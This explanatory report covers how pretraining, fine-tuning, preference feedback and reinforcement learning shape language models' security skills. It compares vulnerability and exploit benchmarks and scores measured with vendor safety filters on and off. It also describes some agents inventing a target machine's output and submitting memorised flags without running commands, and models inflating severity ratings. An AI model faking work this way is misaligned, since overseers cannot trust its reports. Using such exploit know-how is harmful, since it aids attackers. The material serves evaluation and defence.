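# How training data, human feedback and fine-tuning shape a language model's security capabilities

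## How a base model becomes a security model: the stages and the terms

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text and writes by choosing one piece after another. A model trained on enough source code can also read and write programs. When developers connect it to a command line, it becomes an agent, a system that runs commands, reads the output and chooses the next command. People now use such agents in computer security, where much of the work is finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that let someone break its security rules. Defenders look for vulnerabilities to repair them, while attackers look for them to write exploits, which are programs or inputs that use a vulnerability to do something those rules forbid. Both sides need many of the same skills, so anyone who trains a model for security has to consider separately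 what the model can do and which requests it will refuse.

Several stages of training shape a model's answers, and each stage tends to change the model differently. A model may learn how memory errors work from text, how to run a debugger from recorded sessions, and when to refuse from human judgements.

Full accounts of the training sequence are rare. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers the data and training of three models in about a page and gives no quantities. The *XekRung Technical Report* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's security laboratory, gives more detail. It follows a security model of 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) from its starting point, Alibaba's general model Qwen3-8B, through every later stage. XekRung is much smaller than the systems of OpenAI or Anthropic, but the order of its training is typical enough to use as a guide.

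### Learning to predict text

The data for pretraining are ordinary documents: web pages, books, papers, source code. Software cuts them into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model has to predict each token from the ones before it. Zeng and colleagues put the corpus behind Meta's Llama models at more than 15 trillion tokens. For a text of T tokens, the quantity that training pushes down is the next-token loss:

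L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and p for the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The formula averages the negative natural logarithm of p over every position in the text. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.61. Training adjusts θ in small steps to lower the average.

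Pretraining teaches a model some security knowledge whether or not its developers intend it, even though nothing in the formula is specific to security. The ordinary web contains plenty of patches (code changes that repair flaws) and write-ups of attacks. The model lowers its loss on a patch by predicting how programmers repair flaws, and on a write-up by predicting what happened next in the attack. The result of pretraining is a base model, which predicts text and has not been trained to act as an assistant. It may respond to a question with an answer or with five more questions, since both are plausible continuations.

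Continued pretraining uses the same training objective as pretraining, but on different text. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 5 billion tokens of security material, including vendors' write-ups, system logs and patched code. That is about a three-thousandth of the Llama figure, and the stage mostly adjusts probabilities in a model that has already learned language and programming. The model gets better at security terms, the catalogue numbers of known flaws and the format of crash logs, but it may get worse at everything else. Zeng and colleagues therefore tried different proportions of code, mathematics, general text and security text, and compared the results on security and general tests before choosing a mixture.

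Mid-training comes next and uses the same loss on less common kinds of documents. XekRung's mid-training data include whole code repositories, in which the model has to follow a function call from one file into another, records of agents at work, written as a repeating cycle of observation, thought and action, and fine-tuning examples flattened into plain text. The share of agent records follows an S-shaped curve, rising fastest halfway through the stage, and the records grow longer over time. Zeng and colleagues argue that such data disrupt basic language learning if introduced too early and are learned poorly if introduced too late. This is plausible, though they publish no comparison run without the schedule. The stage should teach the model to keep track of a job across tens of thousands of tokens, which multi-step security work requires, unlike a quiz.

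### Learning from answers, judgements and results

So far the model continues documents. Supervised fine-tuning gets it to respond. Each example pairs a prompt x with a worked answer y, and the loss counts only the answer:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

This stage uses next-token prediction again, so the model learns to imitate the examples. XekRung had about 300,000 of them, while earlier specialised models typically had 14,000 to 55,000. For many of XekRung's examples, a language model wrote a question and an answer from a security document, a second model answered the same question independently, and the pair was kept only if the two answers agreed. The answers follow rigid formats so that a program can extract a severity score or a flaw's catalogue number. The automatic scoring in XekRung's reinforcement learning depends on these formats.

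A training example can also be a whole session of work. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes 230,935 logged sessions of people doing security work through an agent framework, averaging about 113 user prompts each. The logs include failed commands, tool output that somebody had to interpret, and discussion of which systems were in scope. In his view, security models are limited more by a lack of such records than by the base model's raw ability. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which collected the data and releases them to partners and selected customers, so he has an interest in the claim.

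Preference feedback is useful for qualities that are hard to demonstrate but easy to judge. A person, or a model standing in for one, compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training then makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. Developers use this for tone and helpfulness, and also for refusals, because the preferred answer may be a refusal. Preference feedback is one source of the refusal boundary, the line between requests a model answers and requests it declines.

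XekRung has no separate preference stage. Zeng and colleagues include preferences in reinforcement learning instead. When comparing two answers, they count only the text from the first token where the answers differ. One bad decision can make a function exploitable, and penalising the harmless lines that both versions share would teach the model nothing useful.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses prompts without worked answers, each with a way for a program to check the outcome. The model attempts a prompt several times, the program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable in order to maximise the expected score. XekRung's set has about 120,000 prompts, 70 per cent on security and 30 per cent on general reasoning. In one task, the model reads the description of a known flaw and names its class in a standard catalogue, and the program compares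 that name with the correct one. In others, the model works with tools and earns a reward only for finishing the job, such as a capture-the-flag challenge, a security exercise solved by recovering a hidden string.

Because nobody shows the model how to solve the task, it can find methods that no example contains. It must sometimes succeed, though, or there is nothing to reinforce. Zeng and colleagues leave out prompts on which fewer than 10 per cent or more than 95 per cent of attempts pass. Training typically makes the model succeed reliably where it used to succeed only occasionally.

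Alibaba's team trains its versions of 4 billion parameters or fewer by distillation from a larger model instead of repeating the full pipeline. First, the larger model writes answers for the small one to imitate. Then the small model writes its own answers, the larger model supplies the probabilities it would have assigned at each token, and the loss measures the distance between the two models' probabilities. This second step gives the small model some practice in recovering from its own errors, which it doesn't get from copying good answers.

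XekRung's developers published scores only for the finished model, so readers cannot tell how much each training stage contributed. The developers credit continued pretraining with knowledge, fine-tuning with instruction-following, and reinforcement learning with sharper analysis. All fifteen of their security tests involve answering a question or labeling a text. XekRung does well on them for its size, but they don't measure whether it could find or exploit a new vulnerability. Zeng and colleagues postponed tests of agent work until they have a larger model.

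### The tasks inside the word "cyber"

People call a model "good at cyber" whether it passes a certification quiz or takes over a browser. "Cyber" covers at least seven tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

XekRung's tests mostly measure factual recall. One of them, CyberMetric, has up to 10,000 multiple-choice questions on security standards and publications. Another, CTIBench, includes labelling tasks such as matching a flaw to its class.

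Finding a vulnerability means starting from a program with no description of what is wrong with it. The established automatic method is fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of random input and watches for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service has fuzzed open-source projects continuously since 2016 and has found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities. OSS-Fuzz relies on sanitizers, which are checks that a compiler builds into a program so that it stops and reports a memory error as soon as one occurs.

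AI developers now use these projects and checks to test their models. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's version, which runs a model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects and grades the worst crash from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (full control over what the program executes next). SEC-bench Pro, which OpenAI uses, is a narrower test of discovery. It covers 183 flaws in two browser engines and gives the model the relevant source files and a broad category of flaw as hints.

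Reproducing a known vulnerability is easier to pose and much easier to mark. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, collected 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 projects, nearly all by way of OSS-Fuzz. The agent receives the old code and a short description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. The input passes if it sets off a sanitizer in the version before the patch and sets off nothing in the version after. A lucky crash from some other bug therefore fails. CyberGym has four levels of help:

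- the code alone, which amounts to a discovery test;
- the code and the description, which is the standard setting;
- the location of the crash as well;
- the patch as well, together with the repaired code.

When the benchmark appeared in 2025 the best agents solved about a fifth of it. That figure is now of historical interest.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests exploit writing, the step after reproducing a flaw. The agent receives an input that already triggers the flaw and must write an exploit that runs code without permission. The 898 cases come from ordinary applications, V8 (the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome) and the Linux kernel. To prove that the exploit works, the agent must retrieve a secret string that it can reach only with privileges it should not have. A judging model then checks that the agent used the intended flaw.

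A bare pass or fail hides how far a failed attempt got, which is why Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, split the way from bug to takeover into 16 machine-checked steps. The steps fall into five tiers: reaching the faulty code, triggering the bug, gaining controlled access to memory inside V8's protective sandbox, gaining it outside, and taking control. They use only 41 bugs, all in V8, and leave the engine's normal protections on. (They number the tiers downwards, so that tier 1 is full control. On Anthropic's scale tier 1 is a plain crash.)

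A model that can crash a program often can't turn the crash into a working exploit. In Lee and Brumley's test, the eight publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and crashed the engine, but only GPT-5.5 gained full control, and only on one bug. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners, ran code of its choosing on 18 of the 41 bugs. Results on Anthropic's own tiered scale show the same gap. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, produced well over two hundred crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and one at tier 3, while Mythos Preview took full control of ten programs.

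Capture-the-flag scores can mislead in the same way. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of OpenAI's three models, solved 96.7 per cent of a hard set of challenges. But when OpenAI ran it for days at a time against widely used, well-defended software, it found credible flaws but produced no complete exploit.

A multi-step intrusion combines many such actions across a network. Evaluators measure it on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent moves from machine to machine towards a goal. OpenAI reports results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release. On a 32-step range modelled on a corporate network, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10. The institute treated the results as evidence about small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered, and warned that real company networks are larger and more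 complicated.

Patching and reporting are the least measured of the seven. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests discovery, reproduction and repair together on 920 vulnerabilities in 139 projects. The evidence on reporting, which means telling a maintainer what is wrong and how urgent it is, comes from people checking the model's work. According to Carlini and colleagues, contractors for Anthropic reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of cases. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that 14 of 27 findings had a severity rating that did not fit, and that 13 of those ratings were too high. Both counts may be accurate, because the samples are different and Anthropic sent its contractors the bugs that looked most severe. Severity depends on how people deploy the software,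 which the source code often does not show.

| Task | What the model must produce | Tests | Who has a use for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | An answer or a label | CyberMetric, CTIBench | Everyone in the field |
| Finding a vulnerability | An input that exposes a flaw nobody described | Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz runs, SEC-bench Pro | Both sides |
| Reproducing a known one | An input that triggers the described flaw | CyberGym | Both sides |
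| Writing an exploit | Unauthorised code execution, or steps towards it | ExploitGym, ExploitBench | Both sides |
| Multi-step intrusion | A path through a simulated network | Cyber ranges | Attackers and authorised testers |
| Patching | A repair | CyberGym-E2E | Mainly defenders |
| Reporting | An accurate account with a fair severity rating | Expert review | Mainly defenders |

Four of the rows (finding, reproducing, exploiting and intruding) are dual-use, meaning that the same output serves both attack and defence. ExploitGym (Wang et al.) points out that a working exploit can show a defender how severe a flaw is, which patch to write first and whether a protection works. Patching can also help attackers, because a published patch shows where the flaw was, and attackers study patches to target machines that have not installed them. The CyberGym level that gives the model the most information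 reproduces this situation.

### Capability, compliance and safeguards

Whichever task a test measures, its score depends on three properties that are easy to run together. Capability is what a model can do when it tries. Compliance is how often it attempts what someone asks instead of refusing. A system-level safeguard is a filter or monitor outside the model that blocks requests or outputs. Training determines capability and compliance. An operator can switch a system-level safeguard on or off without touching the model at all. For any one test, the success rate is a product:

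score = P(the safeguards let the request through) × P(the model attempts it, once through) × P(the model succeeds, once it attempts)

A low score can come from any of the factors. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 solved 120 of the 898 cases (13.4 per cent) with OpenAI's filters turned off under access programmes for approved security researchers, and none with the default filters on. The filters stopped the agent before it used any tool in 88.2 per cent of cases, and in the rest it never got past initial exploration. The model was equally skilled in both runs, but someone who saw only the second would conclude that it cannot write exploits.

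Switching off the filters does not isolate capability either, because the model keeps the refusals it learned in training. GPT-5.4 still declined 36 of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, solved 15. Wang and colleagues read the records and found that the newer model often stopped early because it had concluded that the flaw was not exploitable. This could be due to poor judgement or to training that makes the model more likely to give up on this kind of task, and we can't tell which from the number of tasks solved.

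Compliance tests also need the filters off, so that a good result reflects the model's own behaviour. OpenAI therefore runs its tests of disallowed content without system-level safeguards. In deployment, it adds classifiers that monitor the two larger models' internal activity as they generate an answer and can interrupt it.

Even a clean capability score depends on the test conditions. GPT-5.5 obtained the secret string in 210 ExploitGym runs, but only 120 count as successes because in the other 90 it exploited a different flaw from the one being tested. For rating one particular bug, 120 is the right number, but 210 is arguably closer for judging how dangerous the model is. Both figures come from runs with standard protections disabled. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful cases with the protections on, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 21 of its 120 and Mythos Preview in 45 of its 157.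 The two-hour limit also affects the scores, since Mythos Preview was still solving more cases after two hours when it was given six. OpenAI's later ExploitGym runs cover 869 cases instead of 898 and report results at both time limits, so percentages from the two documents are not directly comparable.

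## Security knowledge from pretraining text and code

Security writing is a tiny part of the public web, so developers who want a model to learn more of it have to find it. Continued pretraining uses the same loss function as the original pretraining, so most of the decisions are about the corpus, such as which pages to include, how many copies of each to use, and which texts to place next to each other. Several teams have published their methods and scores. Nearly all of them worked with small open models, usually of 8 billion parameters, and their headline percentages need some explanation.

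### Building the corpus

*PRIMUS* (Yu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical procedure. A team at the security company Trend Micro first collected 191 million tokens from sources it trusted, such as security blogs, Wikipedia articles and vulnerability records (about half the total). It then trained a small classifier to distinguish these documents from random pages of FineWeb, a cleaned copy of the public web of about 15 trillion tokens. The classifier gave every FineWeb page a score between 0 and 1. To choose a cut-off, the team had GPT-4o judge 50 pages from each band of scores. Fewer than half of the pages scoring below 0.003 were about security, so the team made that the cut-off and kept 15.3 billion tokens.

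Where to draw that line is a judgement call. Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026), in *RedSage*, ran a different classifier over the same crawl and kept 89.8 billion tokens, nearly six times as many. Even that is only 0.6 per cent of FineWeb. (A developer who wants to keep security knowledge out of a model can use the same kind of classifier to throw pages away.)

The next step removes duplicates, because the web holds many copies of the same advisory. Yu and colleagues used a standard method called MinHash. It breaks each document into overlapping five-word sequences and computes 112 short fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. If two documents share a fraction s of their sequences, any one fingerprint matches with probability s. The software treats the documents as duplicates when all eight fingerprints in at least one group match:

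P(duplicate) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

That is 5 per cent for documents that share half their sequences, 77 per cent for those that share three quarters, and almost 100 per cent for those that share nine tenths. Removing near-copies cut the 15.3 billion tokens to 2.57 billion, a reduction of about five sixths.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether removing duplicates matters. They trained the same model on two samples of 0.23 billion tokens, one of them deduplicated, and the model trained on the deduplicated sample did clearly better on multiple-choice security questions. Because the samples were the same size, the difference must come from variety rather than volume, and few other experiments on security corpora isolate one cause as well.

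Cleaning can also remove useful security text. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues at Cisco (2025) report in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* that they avoided FineWeb for this reason. FineWeb's filter drops pages that don't look enough like English, and a vulnerability record full of version numbers and links often doesn't. A common quality filter also rejected pages from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. General models may therefore see less of the densest security text than the size of their training data suggests. Cisco's team instead crawled 4 tebibytes of material and kept 25 gibibytes of text, or 5.1 billion tokens.

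RedSage was trained on far less web text than its initial corpus contained. Suryanto and colleagues mixed general educational pages into their 89.8 billion tokens, removed duplicates, and had 46.8 billion left. They split these into 20 chunks by date and stopped training after five to save computing time. The model therefore saw 11.7 billion tokens of web text, some of it general, from only part of the period the crawl covers. It was then trained on 0.85 billion tokens from hand-picked sources, including tool manuals, security frameworks and accounts of penetration tests (authorised attacks on a client's systems).

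### What the added text changes

Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's assistant model, on their curated and web text together and report that its aggregate score rose from 2.29 to 2.66, a relative improvement of 15.88 per cent. The aggregate is the sum of six scores between 0 and 1, minus the model's average error when it predicts a flaw's severity on a ten-point scale.

About half of that rise comes from the severity test, where the error fell from 1.27 to 1.09 points. The sum of the other six scores rose by 5.2 per cent, an average of about 3 percentage points per test, but the gains were uneven. Scores for mapping a described flaw to its class in the standard catalogue rose by 8.7 points, from 59.1 to 67.8 per cent, while scores on two quizzes, CyberMetric and SecEval, rose by 1 point and 0.4 points respectively.

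Kassianik and colleagues found the same pattern with their own corpus. They continued pretraining Meta's base model Llama 3.1 8B on it to produce Foundation-Sec-8B, then compared the new model with the original and with the 70-billion-parameter version. The scores below are percentages averaged over ten trials.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Foundation-Sec-8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench, multiple choice | 62.3 | 66.2 | 67.8 |
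| CTIBench, mapping a flaw to its class | 63.0 | 72.0 | 70.9 |
| CyberMetric, 500 questions | 84.8 | 84.8 | 91.8 |
| SecBench | 73.5 | 72.3 | 83.2 |

On one task the small model matches a model almost nine times its size (its 1.1-point lead is within the spread between trials). It gained nothing on broad security knowledge, where the larger model stayed 7 to 11 points ahead. Domain text seems to make up for size when the task depends on a particular catalogue that the model hasn't been trained on enough, but not in general.

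The other published gains are similar in size. Suryanto and colleagues report that RedSage beats comparable models by up to 5.59 points on security tests, though that figure includes the effect of later fine-tuning. The claimed gain from CyLLM-DAP, a framework for this kind of training, is up to 4.75 per cent. Both figures are best cases, so they add little to the evidence.

### Quality against quantity

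*Domain adapting LLMs for cyberecurity awareness*, a master's thesis at Aalto University (Salahuddin, 2025), seems to show that much less text is enough. Salahuddin continued the pretraining of three models on corpora of 1 million, 50 million and 118.8 million tokens. The adapted models beat the Primus model, which had trained on 2.77 billion tokens, on three benchmarks. This might mean that a small, clean corpus is better than one 23 times as large.

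The comparison provides only limited support because most of the models differ in size. Salahuddin's models had 8, 14 and 70 billion parameters, and only the smallest can be fairly compared with the Primus model, which has 8 billion. Even without modification, Llama 3.1 70B scored 91.8 per cent on CyberMetric in Cisco's tests, higher than the 86.6 per cent that Yu and colleagues report for their best Primus model.

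The choice of tests also matters. Salahuddin used CTIBench's multiple-choice questions (where the Primus corpus added 2.6 points), CyberMetric (1.0) and SecEval (0.4), three of the tests on which the corpus made the least difference. Beating Primus on these tests therefore means beating a model that had barely improved. The thesis leaves out severity prediction and flaw classification, where most of the Primus gain came from.

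Other results suggest that the answer depends on the task. Yu and colleagues also trained on each part of their corpus separately. The 191 million curated tokens raised the aggregate score by 2.1 per cent, and the 2.57 billion web tokens raised it by 11.5 per cent. Kassianik and colleagues tested the Primus model that had seen only the curated text. On multiple-choice questions it scored 66.0 per cent, about the same as Foundation-Sec-8B, which was trained on 5.1 billion tokens. On flaw classification it scored 62.2 per cent, slightly below Llama without the further training, while Foundation-Sec-8B scored 72.0 per cent.

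A small curated corpus appears to be enough for a model to recall facts in a quiz, and more text adds little to that ability. Learning to classify hundreds of thousands of differently worded flaws seems to require a large amount of text. *Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models* (2025) also reports diminishing returns, with clear gains from 400 million tokens and smaller gains between there and a billion, but its model had only 125 million parameters and its training text was unrelated to security.

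Developers can also get more out of the text they have by rewriting it. In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) started with a small set of expert-vetted documents. They had a language model paraphrase each one, turn it into a textbook chapter or blog post, write short questions and answers about it, and explain the severity scores it contained. The idea is that a model learns a fact more reliably from several different phrasings than from repeated copies of one. Over the whole course of training, security scores rose by 13.1 points for their 8-billion-parameter model and by 8.6 points for their 32-billion-parameter model. They attribute the gain to mid-training and fine-tuning, not to the preference training that followed. One weakness is that the same model, Qwen-30B-A3B, wrote and graded the texts, so it can miss its own mistakes when grading.

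### Putting related documents together

Zeng and colleagues went further with XekRung and changed what goes into a single training document. Pretraining software usually fills each sequence with unrelated texts, one after another. With a next-token loss, the model can only learn to use earlier text to predict later text, so if the description of a flaw and the code that contains it never share a sequence, no prediction depends on the link between them. XekRung's developers linked the two in several ways.

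Some training data pairs raw security artefacts with plain-language explanations. Security analysts read disassembled programs, recorded network traffic and crash reports from fuzzers, which consist largely of addresses and hexadecimal bytes. A model learns little from predicting these bytes because most of them are close to arbitrary. When an explanation follows the artefact, the model has to predict words like "buffer" or "overflow" from the bytes, which is roughly what an analyst does. However, another model writes the explanations, so its misreadings become training targets.

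The developers grouped documents by vulnerability. Software puts the advisory, threat report and demonstration code for the same flaw into one sequence, with the most informative document first. This could teach a model how one flaw looks in different kinds of text. The order also affects which skill the model is trained in, which the developers don't discuss. Predicting code from an advisory that comes before it resembles reproducing a known vulnerability, while predicting the advisory from the code is closer to finding one. Ranking documents by informativeness leaves to chance which of these skills the training develops.

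Some training data pairs vulnerable code with its patch and the repaired version. Nothing in a flawed function on its own marks the faulty line, and a model that learns only from such code may also learn to write it. The flawed and repaired versions differ by only a few tokens, and a model that predicts those tokens well must have learned something about what was wrong.

They also kept sequences of commits, the recorded changes to a project, in the order programmers made them. These sequences may show steps that a finished patch leaves out, such as a bug report, a first guess at the cause, a partial fix and a better one. Some samples include review comments and the revisions made in response. A model could learn from these that first attempts fail and what people do next, which matters for an agent that has to recover from its own errors.

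A last technique creates connections over long distances. The software looks for places in a document where the model is very unsure of the next token. It measures this by the entropy

H = −Σᵥ p(v) · log p(v)

where the sum runs over every possible next token v. H is zero when the model is certain and large when many tokens seem equally likely. The software then searches other documents for passages that bring H down at that place, and puts those passages, shuffled, in front of the original text. The model is thus rewarded for finding a useful clue many pages back.

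All of these ideas are reasonable, and the developers tested none of them separately.

### XekRung's scores and the cost of forgetting

Across 15 security tests, XekRung averages 81.04 per cent, compared with 72.01 per cent for Qwen3-8B, the model it started from. The 9-point gain reflects all of its training, but the individual scores give some idea of where the gain came from.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | XekRung |
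|---|---|---|
| CTIBench, multiple choice | 37.64 | 70.52 |
| CTIBench, mapping a flaw to its class | 54.50 | 77.30 |
| CTIBench, predicting severity | 84.15 | 92.12 |
| CTIBench, naming attack techniques | 25.41 | 73.39 |
| Average of the other eleven | 79.85 | 82.03 |

The four CTIBench tasks account for 82 per cent of the total gain. The model was also rewarded on three of them (classes, severity and techniques) during reinforcement learning. The other eleven tests are multiple-choice quizzes, where knowledge from the corpus should show, and their scores rose by about 2 points on average. Qwen3-14B, a larger general model with no special security training, averages 77.32 on all fifteen. These results are little evidence for or against XekRung's corpus design, but they suggest that the corpus alone did not produce the 9-point gain.

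XekRung's average on 35 general tests fell only slightly, from 73.31 to 72.54. Any fall is a sign of catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same parameters store everything a model knows, and a training loss computed only on security text doesn't penalize the model for getting worse at other things. Developers have checked for this for years. *CySecBERT* (2022) describes security training for BERT, an older and much smaller language model, followed by a test on a task outside security.

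An average score can hide how much a model has forgotten. XekRung lost 13.6 points on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, and 12 points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. It gained 8.2 points on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of academic knowledge. The two losses matter more than the average to someone who needs a model to read long incident reports closely.

The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing general text back in. If r is the share of general text, training in effect minimises

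L = (1 − r) · L(security) + r · L(general)

A higher replay ratio, r, protects old abilities but leaves less room for new ones. Suryanto and colleagues set it at 30 per cent for RedSage. Cisco meant its corpus for Foundation-Sec-8B to contain only security documents, and the model lost a modest 2.4 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge across many subjects. RedSage's developers reported gains on general tests, but only after also fine-tuning it on general instructions, so the two results are not directly comparable.

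In the Primus work, continued pretraining caused a different kind of loss. Yu and colleagues began with an assistant model, which then tended to extend a user's text instead of following the instruction in it. Fine-tuning on about a thousand examples restored most of this ability, bringing the model to 7.91 out of 10 on a conversation test where the original had scored 8.35. The team then merged the parameters of the two models, weighting the security model at 75 per cent and the original at 25 per cent. The merged model scored 8.29 and kept nearly all of the security gains. *The Road of Adaptive AI for Precision in Cybersecurity* (2025) recommends a more cautious option, freezing the original parameters and training a small set of added ones.

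### From quiz scores to real flaws

Like XekRung's tests, the Primus and Foundation-Sec tests consist of questions and labelling tasks, so it is hard to say what a higher score means for a model's ability to find or exploit a real flaw. CTIBench's classification task, for example, gives the model a description of a flaw that somebody has already found and understood. Kassianik and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design or optimise their model for coding tasks.

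The scores also vary widely between papers. Kassianik and colleagues left out SecEval because models' scores are too close together near the top, with Llama 3.1 8B at 86 per cent. On the same benchmark, Yu and colleagues measured 49.7 per cent for the assistant version of that model, and Zeng and colleagues measured 38.6. Differences in the prompt and in how answers are extracted must account for much of this gap, which is several times larger than any gain from continued pretraining. In XekRung's comparison, the rival model SecGPT-14B scores 3.71 per cent on severity prediction, where every other model scores above 75, almost certainly because it gave its answers in the wrong format. Qwen3-8B may have had the same problem on CTIBench's four-option questions, where it scores 37.64 per cent, since it scores above 80 on most of the other quizzes. Part of XekRung's largest gains may come from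 practice in answering in the required format.

Several of the quizzes no longer separate strong models from weak ones. On CyberMetric's 10,000 questions, Qwen3-8B scores 84.9 per cent and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 scores 87.7. When such different models score within 3 points of each other, the test can't predict which would be better at attacking a browser.

This knowledge can still be useful. A model whose training data never mentions memory being used after its release is unlikely to flag that bug in an unfamiliar program. Background knowledge may also produce the first successes that reinforcement learning builds on. There is a little evidence that it gives later training a head start. In Cisco's internal tests, Foundation-Sec-8B beat Llama 3.1 8B by over 10 per cent after both had been adapted to extract attack techniques from reports, and Ovadia and colleagues found that their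 model was a better starting point for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It seems fair to treat continued pretraining as preparation for a security skill, though the published scores don't show the skill itself.

### Memory and skill

A high score may also mean that the training data contained the answers, which researchers call contamination. This can happen even without a copy of the test in the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists indirect sources, including blog posts, teaching materials and written solutions that keep a problem's structure but change the wording.

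Security benchmarks are especially prone to having their answers appear in training data, because the people who write them and the people who build corpora draw on the same public records. CTIBench tests whether a model can give the class and severity of catalogued flaws, and the public entries often state both. To guard against this, Ovadia and colleagues deleted the records behind the benchmark's questions before any rewriting, avoided the multiple-choice format in their synthetic text, and removed training text that shared 13 consecutive words with a test. For PrimeVul, a benchmark for detecting vulnerable code, they also removed code whose fix appeared in the test set.

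RedSage's own benchmark has 30,000 multiple-choice questions, which a language model wrote from the same curated documents that RedSage had trained on. Suryanto and colleagues removed fine-tuning examples that closely resembled a question, but the source documents stayed in the pretraining data. The benchmark can fairly test whether RedSage retained that material, but it is a poor way to compare RedSage with models that weren't trained on it.

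Overlap between training and test data does not always raise a score. The curated part of the Primus corpus holds 559,054 vulnerability entries, which makes it a likely source of leaked answers, but training on that part alone improved flaw classification by only 1.9 points and slightly worsened severity prediction. The model had presumably seen some of the answers but could not recall them.

Memory is harder to separate from skill in capture-the-flag challenges. Players publish their solutions after a competition, and a model trained on these write-ups learns both methods that may work elsewhere and the paths to particular hidden strings. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of automated penetration testing, describes the extreme case, in which some models write out an entire session in a single response, invent the target machine's output, and finish with a memorised string without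 running a command.

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) cites figures from *CTFusion* (2026), a benchmark based on live competitions. Agents solved 14.4 per cent of an older, reused set of challenges and 6.3 per cent of live ones, for which no solutions existed yet. Memorised solutions may not explain the whole difference, because the live challenges may have been harder. A second comparison gives more direct evidence that agents use published solutions. An agent's score rose from 12.59 to 24.07 per cent when it could search the web, and several of the strings it submitted came from such solutions.

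Recalling a known solution works well for a defender who faces a known flaw, but it doesn't help with a flaw that nobody has described. To check whether a model recalled a solution or worked it out, evaluators can use challenges published after its training data ends, or read the record of each attempt to see whether the model's own actions led to the answer.

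## Learning from worked demonstrations and from stronger models

After training a model on enough text about security, developers train it on worked answers written by people or, more often now, by a stronger model. Imitating these answers can teach the model the layout of an answer, a procedure for reaching it, or new facts. Developers can rarely tell from a higher test score which of these the model learned.

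The format of the demonstrations alone can greatly affect a model's score. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to repair software in one agent framework. In a different framework built for security, it solved none of 323 capture-the-flag challenges because it failed to follow basic instructions. After fine-tuning on 9,464 example sessions in the new framework's format, it solved 46 per cent of the easiest set. An ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size solved 34 per cent of that set with no such training, so much of the gain probably came from learning the format.

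Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning should teach facts. When a worked answer contains a fact the model doesn't know, training on it makes the model more likely to state that fact, but may also teach it to give specific answers without any basis. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, cite earlier research that found models invented more answers after this kind of training, and conclude that post-training should not try to add security knowledge.

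### Two views of what the examples are for

Weerawardhena and colleagues at Cisco built Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, an assistant version of the Foundation-Sec-8B base model. They relied on continued pretraining to teach security knowledge and used little security content in the later stages, partly because they found that a lot of security material in the examples made it harder to tell whether a better score meant better generalisation. Open fine-tuning datasets also contain little security material, which made up between 0.2 and 1.8 per cent of the prompts in the eight that the team analysed.

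The resulting assistant is better at conversation than Meta's assistant of the same size, scoring 35.5 against 24.5 on AlpacaEval 2, which estimates how often people would prefer a model's answers. Its one strong security skill is mapping flaws to their class, which it did correctly in 69.2 per cent of cases, compared with 62.3 for Meta's 70-billion-parameter assistant. But it lost between 1 and 4 points on four of the six security tests, and nearly 8 on MMLU. With five example questions in the prompt, the assistant and its base model scored about the same on three security tests, so fine-tuning seems to have kept the knowledge from pretraining without adding to it.

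In *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, Levi, Ohayon and colleagues at IBM (2026) argue that earlier projects put too much weight on pretraining and neglected expert-designed examples supported by documents. Their CyberPal 2.0 models have 4 to 20 billion parameters. The training data began as 403,000 questions and answers that the group had earlier derived from public catalogues, detection rules and similar sources. Many of the answers were short and followed templates.

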